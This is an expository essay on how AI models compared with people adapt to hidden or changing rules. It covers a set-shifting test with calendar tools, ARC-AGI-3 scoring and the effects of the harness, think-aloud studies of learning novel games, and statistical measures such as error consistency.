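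Part of the difficulty may be keeping track of the current guess. When the researchers added automatic notes of which features the model's recent choices had matched and whether those choices were right, scores tended to improve. The improvement was clearest on the hard image version, but even there it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also found roughly the same conditions hard as people did, while the other eight models didn't. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models share some structure with human cognition. The comparison covers both the card sort and a spatial memory test, so the agreement may have little to do with rule-shifting. They are more careful when discussing limitations, writing that even equal scores wouldn't show that a model thinks like a person or has the same underlying mechanism.

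### When the tool that works changes silently

Set-shifting is harder to score in an agent with several tools than in a person sorting cards, because the person has to choose one pile at a time while the agent can call every tool. This difference is crucial in the test that Ye (2026) presents in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*.

In the main version, the agent receives a new request to arrange a meeting each turn. It has three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C. Each group contains five tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and tools from the other two return only a failure message. The tool descriptions don't indicate which group works, and the agent gets no notice when the working group changes.

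Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways for another 25 turns:

- A works again, which Ye calls a reversal.
- B goes on working, which serves as the control.
- C works for the first time.

The first and third continuations then split in the same three ways for a final 25 turns, giving nine endpoints in all. Because the branches share their history up to the split, a consistent difference between them must come from the shift. This is a paired design like AGNI's, except that the pairing starts mid-session.

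The score is the product

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share of the agent's calls to the three groups that went to the working one after boundary $k$, and $K$ is the number of boundaries so far. An agent that always sends half its calls to the working group scores 0.5 after one boundary and 0.25 after two, even if it completes every request.

Ye measures completion separately. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the supporting tools it needs and takes no forbidden action, such as sending an e-mail the user didn't ask for. The table gives each model's score after the second boundary, followed in brackets by the share of turns it completed.

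| | A works again | B goes on working | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 (100%) | 0.28 (98%) | 0.14 (87%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.41 (75%) | 0.82 (94%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.45 (74%) | 0.64 (80%) | 0.15 (39%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.31 (99%) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.06 (60%) |

After the reversal, GPT-5.5 completed every turn and scored 0.27. It scored 0.28 in the control, where there was nothing to switch to, so a failure to switch back to A doesn't explain the score. In both branches, about half its calls went to the working group, and the rest went to groups that had stopped working or hadn't worked yet. DeepSeek outscored GPT-5.5 in all three branches but completed fewer turns in each.

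The shift did affect DeepSeek's own score, which was 0.82 in the control and 0.41 after the reversal, from the same starting point. The average combines good and bad runs, because DeepSeek usually committed to one group and its score depended on whether that group worked. In one of the bad runs, it settled on A at the start and did not respond to the change to B. When C took over at turn 41, it called two tools from A, wrote "All failed" and drafted an e-mail using times from a supporting tool that compares time zones. It did the same in all 25 turns of that window, with only the names and dates changing.

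This behaviour is rigid, but Ye uses the term perseveration only when an agent had settled on the group that worked just before the change. By that standard, perseveration with B was possible in 12 of DeepSeek's 16 runs and 10 of Gemini's. In those runs, when the models left out C after it became the working group, they nearly always went back to B, like a person who keeps matching by colour. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had each settled on B in only two runs. MiMo's main problem was that it had never properly adopted the B rule before the change.

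MiMo's results also show how reversal-learning scores can mislead. MiMo sent 82% of its calls to A when A started working again, but only 40% to B when B kept working. It had never stopped favouring A, so it appeared better at switching back to A than at staying with B.

### Rigidity or insurance

GPT-5.5's extra calls may have been a reasonable safeguard. If tools can stop working without notice, an agent that calls several of them will still get an answer when one fails. Ye points out that such redundancy is a standard way to make systems tolerate faults. GPT-5.5 also rarely followed a fixed routine. It called the same set of groups throughout a 25-turn window in only 9% of cases, compared with 50% for DeepSeek and 66% for MiMo and Gemini.

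But calling extra tools as a precaution helps little in this test, because a broken tool returns an error at once. The agent can call the group that worked last time and try another only if that fails. Calling the other groups too might save a little time on the rare turn when something has changed, but it wastes calls on every other turn. Redundancy would make more sense if a broken tool returned plausible but wrong meeting times, since a second tool could then expose the error.

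If GPT-5.5 were hedging against B failing, one would also expect it to hedge less the longer B worked. Shortly before the second boundary, when B had worked for more than 20 turns, GPT-5.5 sent 52% of its calls to B. The share was still 52% over the next 25 turns of the control, in which B never failed, so the additional evidence apparently made no difference.

The order of the calls within a turn would help distinguish two possibilities. If GPT-5.5 began with a group that had failed many times and only then called the working one, it would resemble the assistant that resubmits the refused card whenever it makes a new booking. If it began with the working group and then checked the others, it would be hedging. Ye's categories record which groups an agent called in each turn, but not the order.

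A third possibility is that GPT-5.5 interpreted the tools as meant to be used together. Ye tested this with tools for other jobs, describing them either as parts of one service or as rival providers. Given five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when they were described as one service and an average of 1.15 when they were described as rivals. The one-service description included the words "you need all of them", so calling all five followed the instruction and is little evidence of a failure to shift. The descriptions in the calendar test are neutral, so an agent may well assume that those tools also go together. Apparent rigidity or caution could then come from how the agent interpreted an underspecified request.

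On this evidence, GPT-5.5 nearly always calls the group that works, so its low score doesn't show perseveration. But it also keeps calling groups that don't work, and these extra calls aren't a well-judged precaution. A score that combines the two behaviours doesn't show whether a user's meetings will get arranged. Ye likewise recommends separately reporting completion, use of the working group and the number of groups called. The branch where C works for the first time is more concerning, because GPT-5.5 left out the only working group in 13% of turns there and failed to complete those requests.

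### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to the prompt that told the agent to reuse the tool that worked most recently and change to another group as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's mean score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini (0.25 to 0.32) hardly changed.

One of DeepSeek's runs under this instruction looks like a textbook shift. It had been using only B when C became the one that worked. In the next turn it tried B and then A, which both failed, and then C, which worked. From then on it used only C.

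The rise to 0.86 overstates how much better GPT-5.5 adapted, because the instruction also told it not to mix groups in the same turn. An agent that had split its calls evenly between two groups could go from 0.25 to nearly 1 after two boundaries just by following that part, without noticing any change sooner. The windows in which C was the working group give clearer evidence. With the instruction, the share of those turns in which the model left C out fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. Both models could evidently detect which group worked and act on it, but didn't do so consistently by default.

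A more informative error message had a much smaller effect. When Ye made failed tools report that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 called all three groups in 17% of turns instead of 32%, but its score on one long path was almost the same (0.05 compared with 0.06). DeepSeek's average also hardly changed. This suggests that the models' difficulty isn't only in interpreting unexplained failures.

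Most of these numbers come from few runs. The four main models had 16 runs each, the tests of the added instruction had eight per model, and the tests of the better error message had five for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek. Ye also reports that stronger models are more likely to keep the working group among their calls and to benefit from the instruction, but four models are too few to establish a trend. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 spread its calls widely when C first worked, as GPT-5.5 did, but sent 97% of them to A when A returned. The harness, meaning the software around the model, may also matter. In four runs with a different harness, GPT-5.5 sent 82% of its calls to A both at the start and after A's return, much more than in the main test.

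Ye didn't test people with the same tools. The usual card-sorting test can't provide the missing human comparison, because it doesn't let people put a card on two piles at once. To find out whether GPT-5.5's habit differs from people's, researchers would have to let people press several buttons per turn and measure how long they kept pressing the ones that had stopped working.

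## How do people and models learn worlds whose rules nobody has explained?

In a novel game, nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the objects are or what counts as winning, whereas the card-sorting test hides only the rule. An agent in a familiar environment with one change, as in AGNI, can still use most of what it knows, but an agent in a novel game starts without a working strategy. It can't recall the rules or the goal, so it has to find both by acting.

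### Why researchers want games that nobody has played

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that older game benchmarks mostly reward practice. Programs that mastered Go or Atari games trained for millions or billions of moves, so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar game. Later benchmarks varied a game's starting position or appearance but often kept its rules. Those that hid or changed the rules tended to use simple games, and most measured only how well the agent played, not how its understanding developed.

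A novel game, as Ying and colleagues define it, has rules, object properties or goals that are unknown, hidden or changing when play begins. A new level of a familiar game doesn't count. To play well, the agent has to build what they call a world model, an internal representation of the environment that it can use to work out what would happen if it acted in a certain way. Some of this knowledge is specific, like a map of New York, and some is general, like the physics that still applies after a move to another city. They describe learning as an update of both:

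$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)\cdots P(\Omega_n \mid \Omega_{n+1})$$

Here $e$ is what the player has observed, $\Omega_1$ is a specific model of this game, and $\Omega_2$ and above are increasingly general knowledge. Suppose a player clicks a green block and it disappears. Clicking might remove any block, or only green ones. Both rules predict what happened equally well, so $P(e \mid \Omega_1)$ is the same for both. Which rule the player favours then depends on $P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)$, for example on a general expectation that games use colour to mark what an object does. Clicking a blue block would show which rule is right, while clicking another green one would not. Ying and colleagues argue that people learn from so little experience partly because they choose informative actions like this, and that they do so from infancy.

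The emphasis on learning from little experience goes back to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how well it performs a particular task. By this standard, a program that beats every beginner at chess after ten million practice games isn't necessarily more intelligent than the beginners. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which built the best-known test of this kind, and is one of Ying's co-authors, so his definition, Ying's proposal and the benchmark are not independent evidence for one another.

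### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

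The designers relied only on knowledge they expect everyone to have: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go". *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules of one game, BP35. Pressing left moves the player one cell if the way is clear. When gravity points up, the player rises into a clear cell above. Clicking a green support removes it. The player has to discover these rules and what completes a level.

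The Foundation also tried to make sure that players couldn't win by accident or by reusing an old solution. A program pressing buttons at random for a million steps had to fail every level after the introductory one. To test whether two games were too similar, the Foundation checked whether one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the Foundation tests commercial models on them but doesn't publish them, and the last 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The Foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because a developer could prepare for them, and it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

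### How people set the standard

The Foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person could attempt a game only once, for up to 30 minutes, but could restart the current level. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Only games that at least two people had finished could enter the benchmark.

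The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the Foundation selected them, and doesn't mean that a typical person finishes a typical game. For the 25 public games, the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* total 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished BP35. Even these figures may slightly overstate how well people do, because the Foundation excluded participants who rushed through games with little effort.

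The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the higher of the two middle counts. Only two people completed BP35's last level, so the higher of their counts is the baseline. Baselines for later levels thus come from a smaller and probably more skilled group than baselines for early ones. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize found that one lucky choice could then set a standard that other players had little chance of matching.

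### Turning actions into a score

A model's score on each level compares its number of actions with the baseline, and its score on a game combines the levels:

$$S_l = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^{2}\right), \qquad E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is the baseline for level $l$, $a_l$ is the number of actions the model took, $n$ is the number of levels in the game and $k$ is the number the model completed. The benchmark score, which ARC Prize calls relative human action efficiency (RHAE), is the average of $E$ over all games. The equation in the Foundation's technical report applies the square after the cap, which would let a level score reach 1.32, but the text of that report and the scoring guide both give 1.15 as the maximum.

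Suppose a game has five levels and the model completes four of them:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.95, and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.95/15, or 39.7%. The formula also caps the score of a model that completed four levels at 10/15, or 66.7%, but this score is already below the cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level loses three-quarters of the credit for that level, and a model that fails to complete only the last level loses a third of the credit for the game. In official runs, the Foundation stops the model once it has used five times the baseline number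 of actions on a level, so a completed level always scores at least 4%.

The average tester scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published recordings that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. That is plausible, since most plays ended before the last level and the formula heavily penalises slow plays.

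The formula counts only actions in the game. A model can reason at length or simulate many possibilities before each move without lowering its score, while people had 30 minutes for the whole game. The Foundation acknowledges that efficiency could also mean using less time, computation or data, and says it chose actions because they allow a standardised comparison between people and machines.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

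These are scores on the semi-private games with the Foundation's standard harness, which treats all models alike:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March 2026 release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

The March score, which uses the revised baseline, is about what a model would get by matching people on the first level of four five-level games and completing nothing else. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when Opus 5 reached 30.2%, it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level.

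Astra's 62.7% is higher than the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester, although Astra played the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. In a run with that harness at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using more actions than people even once they could finish the games.

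Whether Astra acquires skills more efficiently than people, by Chollet's definition, depends on whether you count actions or money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Is the score measuring the model or the harness?

Both September scores come from the same model, but they differ because the two harnesses kept different information between moves. The standard harness keeps any notes the model writes in its replies, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning, so it calls it opaque.

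OpenAI showed in July that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning between actions and condensing the conversation raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn from a partial record.

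ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter adds 36 points when both harnesses use max effort and 45 when both use high effort. Effort affects scores a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, perhaps because the standard harness makes the model reconstruct the game at every move, which takes more reasoning. That doesn't explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

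TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. This is good evidence that the harness matters, but the headline goes too far, because the model still has to produce the insights that a harness preserves. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory settings in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. In the standard harness, it scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

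Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to succeed under them. But it also tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which people in the test centre didn't need to do because they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, for the same reason that letting models reason seemed fairer in the card-sorting test.

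ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the others. In a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0% both ways. The jump in TR87 shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play, but also that the harness's designers deserve some of the credit. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on.

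That article's headline comparison also mixes two sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones, so the scores don't show which model is better.

Tools for writing and running code also affect the comparison between people and models. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs for each game. For TU93, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

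### Whether the games are still new

Keeping games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The Foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Their puzzles store each colour as a number. When Gemini 3 worked on one of these puzzles, its reasoning matched the numbers to the correct colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour or named the benchmark.

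Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The evidence for this is indirect. On Witness, a private test of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built on common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

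A model that states the rules before it acts may be recognising the kind of game instead of learning it. People do this too, so it isn't cheating, but it would mean the game wasn't fully novel for that model. Witness is one person's test, and Ning says the test can't identify what Anthropic used for training. In its account of Astra, ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether the model had practised on similar games. To address the general problem, Ying and colleagues propose continually creating games with new underlying structures, which would make it harder for training to catch up with the test.

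### Testing what the player learned

An action count also combines the actions spent learning how a game works with those spent using that knowledge. Suppose two players each complete a level in 40 actions. One spends 30 on experiments and then walks straight to the exit, while the other wanders until it reaches the exit by chance. They get the same score, but only the player who experimented could predict what would happen if the exit moved.

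Programs can make progress this way. The winner of the Foundation's 2025 preview competition used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then searched among those actions. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on the hidden games. The Foundation describes this approach as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

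AutumnBench, a benchmark by Archana Warrier and others (2026), separates gathering information to learn how a world works from using that knowledge in later tasks, according to Liu and colleagues, whose team includes Warrier. Under such a design, a player in a game like BP35 could experiment freely with the supports and then have to reach a new location. Having merely stumbled on the exit would give the player no advantage.

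AutumnBench's worlds can also contain hidden states and random outcomes, while games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic. If a click always has the same effect in the same situation, one well-chosen click may be enough to learn the effect, but when the effect is random, the player has to gather evidence over many attempts, as in many versions of reversal learning.

Separate tests of learning can be unfair in another way. Liu and colleagues counted 354 rules in the 25 public games, 34 of which aren't needed to finish. A player that ignores those 34 uses its actions sensibly, but it would do badly on a later task that depends on them. The result therefore depends on whether the player knew it would face other tasks.

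### What players say while they learn

Liu and colleagues tried to observe learning directly by asking people to think aloud. They recruited participants online, gave each of them up to three of the public games, and reminded them to keep talking if they were silent for about ten seconds. The analysis covers 144 completed games by 64 people. For comparison, they collected 250 published runs by models on the same 25 games, 100 with a direct interface and 150 with more elaborate harnesses.

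Two of the researchers listed the rules of each game. Code written with help from GPT-5.6 Sol recorded when each rule first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the transcripts and actions to judge when the player first understood each rule. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 97 correct.

Most of their comparisons use 119 successful model runs with three research harnesses, called VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World:

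| | People (144 runs) | Models (119 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Mistaken beliefs about a rule that the player corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Failed attempts at a goal from which the player recovered | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |

People and models used analogies about equally often. One person thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea when it didn't work. A model compared another game to peg solitaire.

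A qualitative description gives a rough account of how something works, without details such as distances or timing. One person playing TU93 said that an enemy followed their path, and they planned to lead it on a detour. They did not mention how far behind it moved. In the same game, a model described a patrolling enemy by five row coordinates and a round trip of eight moves. These examples could mean that people build rougher models of the world than language models do, which may help when there are too many details to track.

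But the harnesses probably explain part of the difference. The full title of *Schema* (2026) indicates that its harness has the model write a working program of the game, which requires more exact rules than "it follows me". People had less reason to be precise. They may also have known more than they said, since estimating a distance by eye is easier than describing it while playing. Having models explain a game to another player in ordinary speech, or having people write exact rules, would help separate how players think from how they have to record it.

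People corrected 73% of their mistaken beliefs and models corrected 76%. With only 15 human mistakes, one more correction would have raised the human rate by almost seven points, so the data can't reveal a small difference. The number of mistakes differs far more, at about one per ten human runs and five per model run. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because models state their beliefs in notes and code, where a reader can check them, while people don't put every change of mind into words. Both groups had about seven failed attempts per run, which supports this explanation because a failed attempt also leaves evidence in the player's actions.

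People also seemed more willing to explore without a hypothesis. Of the actions people took to gather information, 40.6% explored something unfamiliar with no particular hypothesis, compared with 10.7% for models. About half of each group's information-seeking actions tested a hypothesis. But another 35.5% of the models' actions combined several purposes, compared with 0.1% of people's. If many of those included open-ended exploration, the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

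Models showed that they understood a rule an average of 24.4 actions after it first took effect, compared with 90.8 for people. This gap may overstate how much less experience models need, because the instructions told people that detailed speech mattered more than finishing quickly, and a person can use a rule for a while before mentioning it. The averages also leave out every rule for which the researchers found no evidence of understanding.

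All the human runs in the study succeeded. Participants who gave up on a game or ran out of time left the study, and anyone who couldn't finish a practice game never began. A person who kept a wrong belief to the end would be more likely to fail and drop out of the data, so the rate of 11 corrections in 15 probably overstates how often people recover from a mistake. The same applies to the 119 model runs, though perhaps less strongly. Only six of the 75 Schema and OPINE-World runs failed, while more than half of the plays in ARC Prize's tests of people ended before the last level.

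Even a complete record of what a player says can leave out some of what it understands. With the Provider Adapter, Astra finished all 25 public games, but the researchers found evidence that it had understood only 41.2% of the rules it encountered. In the standard harness, it finished 12 games and showed understanding of 77.5%. Astra almost certainly didn't understand less with the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, it had to write down anything it would need later, while the Provider Adapter preserved its reasoning where nobody else could read it.

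## What would show that a model's robustness is like a person's?

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't mean it learned the games the way people do. The claim that a model is as robust as a person could mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Data it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal success | Success rates of people and models on the same tasks, with and without the difficulty | How they succeeded, and at what cost |
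| Equal cost | Actions, questions, time and discarded work, including in failed attempts | What the actions were for |
| Same course of change | A step-by-step record of each person and each run, lined up at the moment of the change | Whether they fail on the same tasks |
| Same mistakes | Results for each person and each model on the same individual tasks | Why they made the mistakes |
| Same process | Experiments in which rival explanations predict different behaviour | Whether the likeness extends beyond those experiments |

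A model can satisfy a later claim on this list without satisfying an earlier one. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-level performance, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which shows errors, uncertainty and variation similar to people's. A model that scores worse than people overall can be more human-like than one that matches their score.

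### Equal success and equal cost

A test that finds no difference between people and a model doesn't show that they are equally robust, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that when people compare the output of two models, an inconclusive result often means that the study had too little data.

To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. Suppose people and a model both succeed at 80% of tasks after a change. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of five percentage points or more, researchers would need about 1,100 independent attempts by people and as many by the model. For a margin of ten points, they would need about 270 each.

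Averages can also match by accident. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the example of personality questionnaires, where people's average scores are often near the middle of the scale. Some statements are scored in reverse, so a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything might score 4 for "I am talkative" and 2 for "I am quiet", for a human-like average of 3. Similarly, if half the requests are unclear, an assistant that asks for clarification on a random half of all requests asks as often as a person who asks only about the unclear ones.

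Measuring the resources used on each task also rules out some of these coincidences, but the units differ between people and models. An assistant might rebook the trip to Porto with 12 tool calls in 20 seconds, and a person with 12 clicks in ten minutes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring speed too, but notes that it depends partly on hardware and networks. It therefore seems best to report actions, questions, time and money separately.

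### The course of change

An average recovery curve can hide how individuals adapt. Suppose a site stops accepting cards while five people are making a series of bookings, and each eventually switches for good to an e-mailed payment link. The first person switches at the second booking, the next at the third, and so on, so the share using the link rises from 20% to 100% in steps of 20 points. A model that picks a payment method at random for each booking, with the probability of picking the link rising by the same steps, produces the same averages over many runs. But in some of those runs the model goes back to the card after using the link, which none of the people do. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to count these returns for each person and each run.

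Repeated runs of one model aren't equivalent to a group of people. A model can be tested on the same change a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs, but a person is surprised by it only the first time. Ying and colleagues point out that one person's errors tend to be more alike than those of different people. A hundred runs could match the spread of answers in a population even if the answers within each run didn't resemble those of one consistent person.

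Two agents can follow different rules even if their individual curves match. One may always switch after two refusals, while the other weighs the evidence that the site has changed. They would behave differently on a site that often refuses valid cards for no reason.

### Mistakes on the same tasks

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with image-recognition programs using a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of tasks on which two agents get the same result, meaning that both succeed or both fail, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

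$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if the two agents failed independently. If each succeeds on 80% of tasks, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If they agree on 70% of tasks, $\kappa$ is 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. The table shows other possibilities for two agents that each solve 80 of 100 tasks.

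| Tasks both fail | Tasks with the same result | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

In the third row, each agent fails 15 tasks that the other solves, although their scores are identical and 70% agreement sounds high.

In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People's error consistency with each other was 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition program, scored only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. These programs are much older than today's language models, so the figures mainly illustrate the method.

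The agreement between people is a reasonable limit on what to expect from a model. By this measure, a model that scores 0.33 with people is as similar to them as they are to each other, so it would be unreasonable to demand a score of 1. A model can still score higher than 0.33 if it fails where people tend to fail, but more consistently than they do. For example, if each person independently has an 80% chance of failing each task in the harder half of a test and a 20% chance in the easier half, two people have a $\kappa$ of 0.36. A model that always fails the harder half and always solves the easier half scores 0.60 with each person.

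Low consistency can also result from random failures. Geirhos and colleagues write that zero consistency implies different strategies, but this holds only if failures depend on the task. If an agent fails one task in five at random, two runs of the same agent have a $\kappa$ of about zero. Researchers should therefore also compare each model with itself over repeated runs.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ as the share of results that one agent would have to copy from another with the same success rate, with the rest independent. A $\kappa$ of 0.06 corresponds to copying 6% of results.

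They also identify two problems that would affect tests of agents. The first is that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 tasks, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, and the three sets in AGNI have only 87 to 140 pairs each. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier image studies, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models weren't statistically significant.

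Second, unequal success rates limit how high $\kappa$ can go. If people solve 80% of tasks and a model solves 95%, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.35, even if people also fail every task that the model fails. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that people get right about half the time, which makes the scores of different models easier to compare.

Error consistency also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. If one agent books Lisbon after the traveller has switched to Porto, and another books Porto but exceeds the €900 limit, they count as agreeing because both failed. A test of changing goals has to score these two mistakes separately, as *Trip+* does.

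### The same process

Two agents can make identical mistakes for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that produce the same sorted list by different steps. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) draw a related distinction between mechanisms that are necessary for a task and ones that are only sufficient. A machine may solve a problem without the mechanism people use, so its success doesn't show that it has that mechanism.

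A claim that a model and a person share a process must also specify the level of description. Ying and colleagues use three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A language model could update its beliefs through the same steps as a person even though it has no neurons. Burnell and colleagues deliberately compare only what systems accomplish, so even a perfect match in their framework wouldn't establish a shared process.

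To identify the steps, researchers can change the situation so that rival explanations would lead to different choices. Suppose a person and an assistant both switch to the e-mailed link after the site refuses the card, and both then need to book a museum on a different site. They would try the card again if they had concluded that the first site had changed, but not if they had concluded that the card was faulty. If people and the model made the same choices here and in several other such cases, that would be evidence that they had drawn the same conclusion. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest withholding or supplying particular information and comparing how people's and models' judgements change.

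### What a human baseline has to report

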